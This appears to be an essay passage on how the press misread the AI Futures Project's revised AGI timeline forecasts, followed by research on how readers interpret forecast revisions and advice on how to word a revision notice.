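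The following month, the AI Futures Project released its new model, and in January the press reported a delay. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, whose headline closely matches that of a *Guardian* story, reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back" his timeline. The forecast for autonomous coding had moved from 2027 to the early 2030s, and the new date for superintelligence was 2034. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* called the change "backpedaling".

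The Irish Examiner included some of the missing context. It described 2027 as a "most likely" guess and quoted Kokotajlo's message from November. It used that message as evidence of the delay, but the message also shows that 2027 was not the group's median at publication.

The AI Futures Project identified three kinds of error in the coverage:

- The *Guardian*, *Inc* and the *Daily Mirror* implied that the group had been confident of 2027.
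- The *Guardian*, the *Independent*, the *Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* compared its old mode with the new model's date using median parameters. The *Post* also compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's new medians.
- The same four papers treated the results on the model's website as Kokotajlo's, when they came from Lifland's inputs.

The group conceded that the second mistake was easy to make, because it hadn't reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. The website had named Lifland as the source of the inputs, but the group changed the default anyway. It also added a paragraph about its uncertainty to the foreword of *AI 2027*.

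The choice of comparison makes a large difference to the apparent size of the revision.

| What the reader compares | April 2025 | Early 2026 | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's most likely year for AGI | 2027 | 2028 or 2029 | One or two years |
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | Two to three years |
| The title and the website's date for superintelligence | 2027 | 2034 | Seven years |

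The newspapers were right that Kokotajlo expected AGI later than before, but they got the size of the change wrong. His median had moved by two years or more, a substantial change for an event he had thought was three years away. One newspaper also published a date for superintelligence that was his colleague's, not his.

The correction didn't reach everyone. On 12 October 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) still reported that Kokotajlo had moved his AGI median from 2027 to 2034. The body of the article contradicts this, giving 2034 as the date for superintelligence. By then Kokotajlo had also moved his forecast earlier twice. According to a reader of the August update, his AGI median was November 2028, more than five years before the date in Voss's headline.

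### The reception of the November 2026 update

Less than a month later, after METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts earlier for the third time that year, in a post called *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*. In the text, they forecast more cautiously that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) will "likely" arrive in 2027 if nobody substantially slows development, so the title had much the same fault as the one in 2025. The group's medians at the first launch were later than 2027, and the event still hasn't happened, but the words "after all" encourage people to think the group had forecast 2027 all along and was now proved right.

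The press made a new mistake in the opposite direction. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) told readers that the group had pulled its timeline forward by five months. That figure came from the group's estimate that AI was already speeding up research as much as the *AI 2027* scenario had expected five months later. The actual revisions were much bigger. Lifland's median for SAR moved from about 2030 to 2027, and Kokotajlo's moved by at least a year.

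The error comes from the post's opening paragraph, which ends with the five-month figure in bold, before the post gives any forecaster's old or new date.

Lifland wrote on X that he was very worried humanity might no longer be in control of its future within three to 12 months, and readers who follow AI closely also had trouble with this phrase. thezvi quotes one reader asking what "no longer in control" meant, and an OpenAI employee replying that some people use such phrases for human extinction and others for a gradual loss of influence. A date is of little use to readers who don't know which outcome it refers to.

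The update added to growing alarm among people who already worried about AI. Mother Jones reports that their most extreme fears used to be about events perhaps a decade away and are now about the next few years. Some more sceptical people also partly changed their minds. But even most of the worried thought the worst risks were probably years away rather than months. OpenAI also published richer data than METR's report and found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress, which strengthened the sceptics' case.

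In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam disagrees with the group's conclusions but describes forecasters at the AI Futures Project and METR as honest people who did their best before companies released data on real work. His most striking comparison, in which the forecast task length is more than 100 times too long, uses the original 2025 scenario, though he acknowledges that the group has since updated its forecasts. A forecaster who publishes revisions should still expect people to keep testing the first version, especially if it was famous.

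### How readers interpret a revised forecast

People tend to treat a revision as the start of a trend. In *Forecasting Forecasts* (2015), Sigrid Møyner Hohle and Karl Halvor Teigen told participants that experts had raised or lowered an earlier estimate, and the participants expected the next estimate to move further in the same direction.

A coherent forecaster's revisions shouldn't follow a predictable trend, because she would already have included any change she expected. Readers have some reason to expect a trend, though, since Nordhaus found that economists' revisions usually continued in the same direction. But anyone who extended Kokotajlo's trend in January 2026 would have expected his next median to be later than 2030, and his next three revisions all moved it earlier.

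The direction of a revision also affects how readers feel about the new number. *Revising Probability Estimates* (Sam Maglio and Evan Polman, 2016) reports ten studies on subjects including the weather, sports and climate change. An event whose probability had risen from 20% to 30% felt closer than one whose probability had fallen from 40% to 30%, and people also acted differently in the two cases. Maglio and Polman attribute this to the same belief in trends.

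This makes reports of a delay risky for anyone who has to prepare for AGI. Early in 2026, Lifland said Kokotajlo still put the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 at about 20%. That chance will probably seem smaller to someone who reads it in a story about AI "buying humanity time" than to someone who hears it from a forecaster who has just raised their estimate from 10%, even though both should make the same plans.

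Experiments on trust are more encouraging for forecasters who revise, though they don't all agree. In *Consistency as a Signal of Skills* (2017), Falk and Zimmermann found that people value consistency in others, and that people who expect to be valued for consistency behave more consistently. Leslie John and colleagues (2019) studied a competition where entrepreneurs pitched their businesses to investors. Most entrepreneurs refused to back down when faced with evidence against their claims, but investors were more impressed by the ones who backed down. In follow-up experiments, people who backed down seemed more intelligent but less confident.

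A weather study by Jessica Burgeno and Susan Joslyn (2020), *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust*, is closer to timeline forecasting. Participants used snow forecasts to decide whether to close schools. They lost some trust in forecasts that changed, but more in forecasts that turned out wrong. A forecaster who hides a revision to look consistent therefore risks losing more trust than publishing it would, if the old forecast is likely to be wrong.

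The gamble is less obviously bad for AI timelines. The participants soon learned which snow forecasts were accurate, because the outcome was known within a day or two. For many years, readers of an AGI forecast may have only its changes to judge it by.

Forecasters who admit uncertainty lose less trust than they may fear, if they express it in numbers. In eleven studies reported in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons, 2018), participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but didn't mind those who gave a range or a probability. By that standard, a forecaster who wrote "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though" would have done better to give a median with a 10% date and a 90% date.

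### What a revision notice should say first

Nobody seems to have tested different ways of announcing a change to an AI timeline, so any advice must rely on these experiments and on the mistakes readers have already made. The first sentence of an announcement should give the old and new values of the same statistic for the same event. Most of the January errors occurred because readers supplied the old value themselves and took it from the title. The November error came from a post that put a different number first.

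The next sentence should give the current probability that the event will happen by some fairly near date. This number matters most to anyone making plans, and the word "later" or "earlier" can easily distort readers' impression of it. The conditions should come next, then the main reason for the change, including how much of it comes from new modelling rather than new evidence.

In January 2026, the AI Futures Project could have written:

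Since April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks has moved from 2028 to December 2030. He still gives it about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. Most of the change comes from a better forecasting model rather than slower AI progress.

The last sentence uses the group's own account of the change. It would also have made the trend harder to imagine, because correcting a model is no particular reason to expect another delay. Journalists could still have correctly reported a two-year slip.

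The title needs the same care, since it may be the only part people share. For the November post, *Our median for a superhuman AI researcher is now 2027* would have been duller but probably no harder to understand, and only the year would have needed changing if the forecast moved again.
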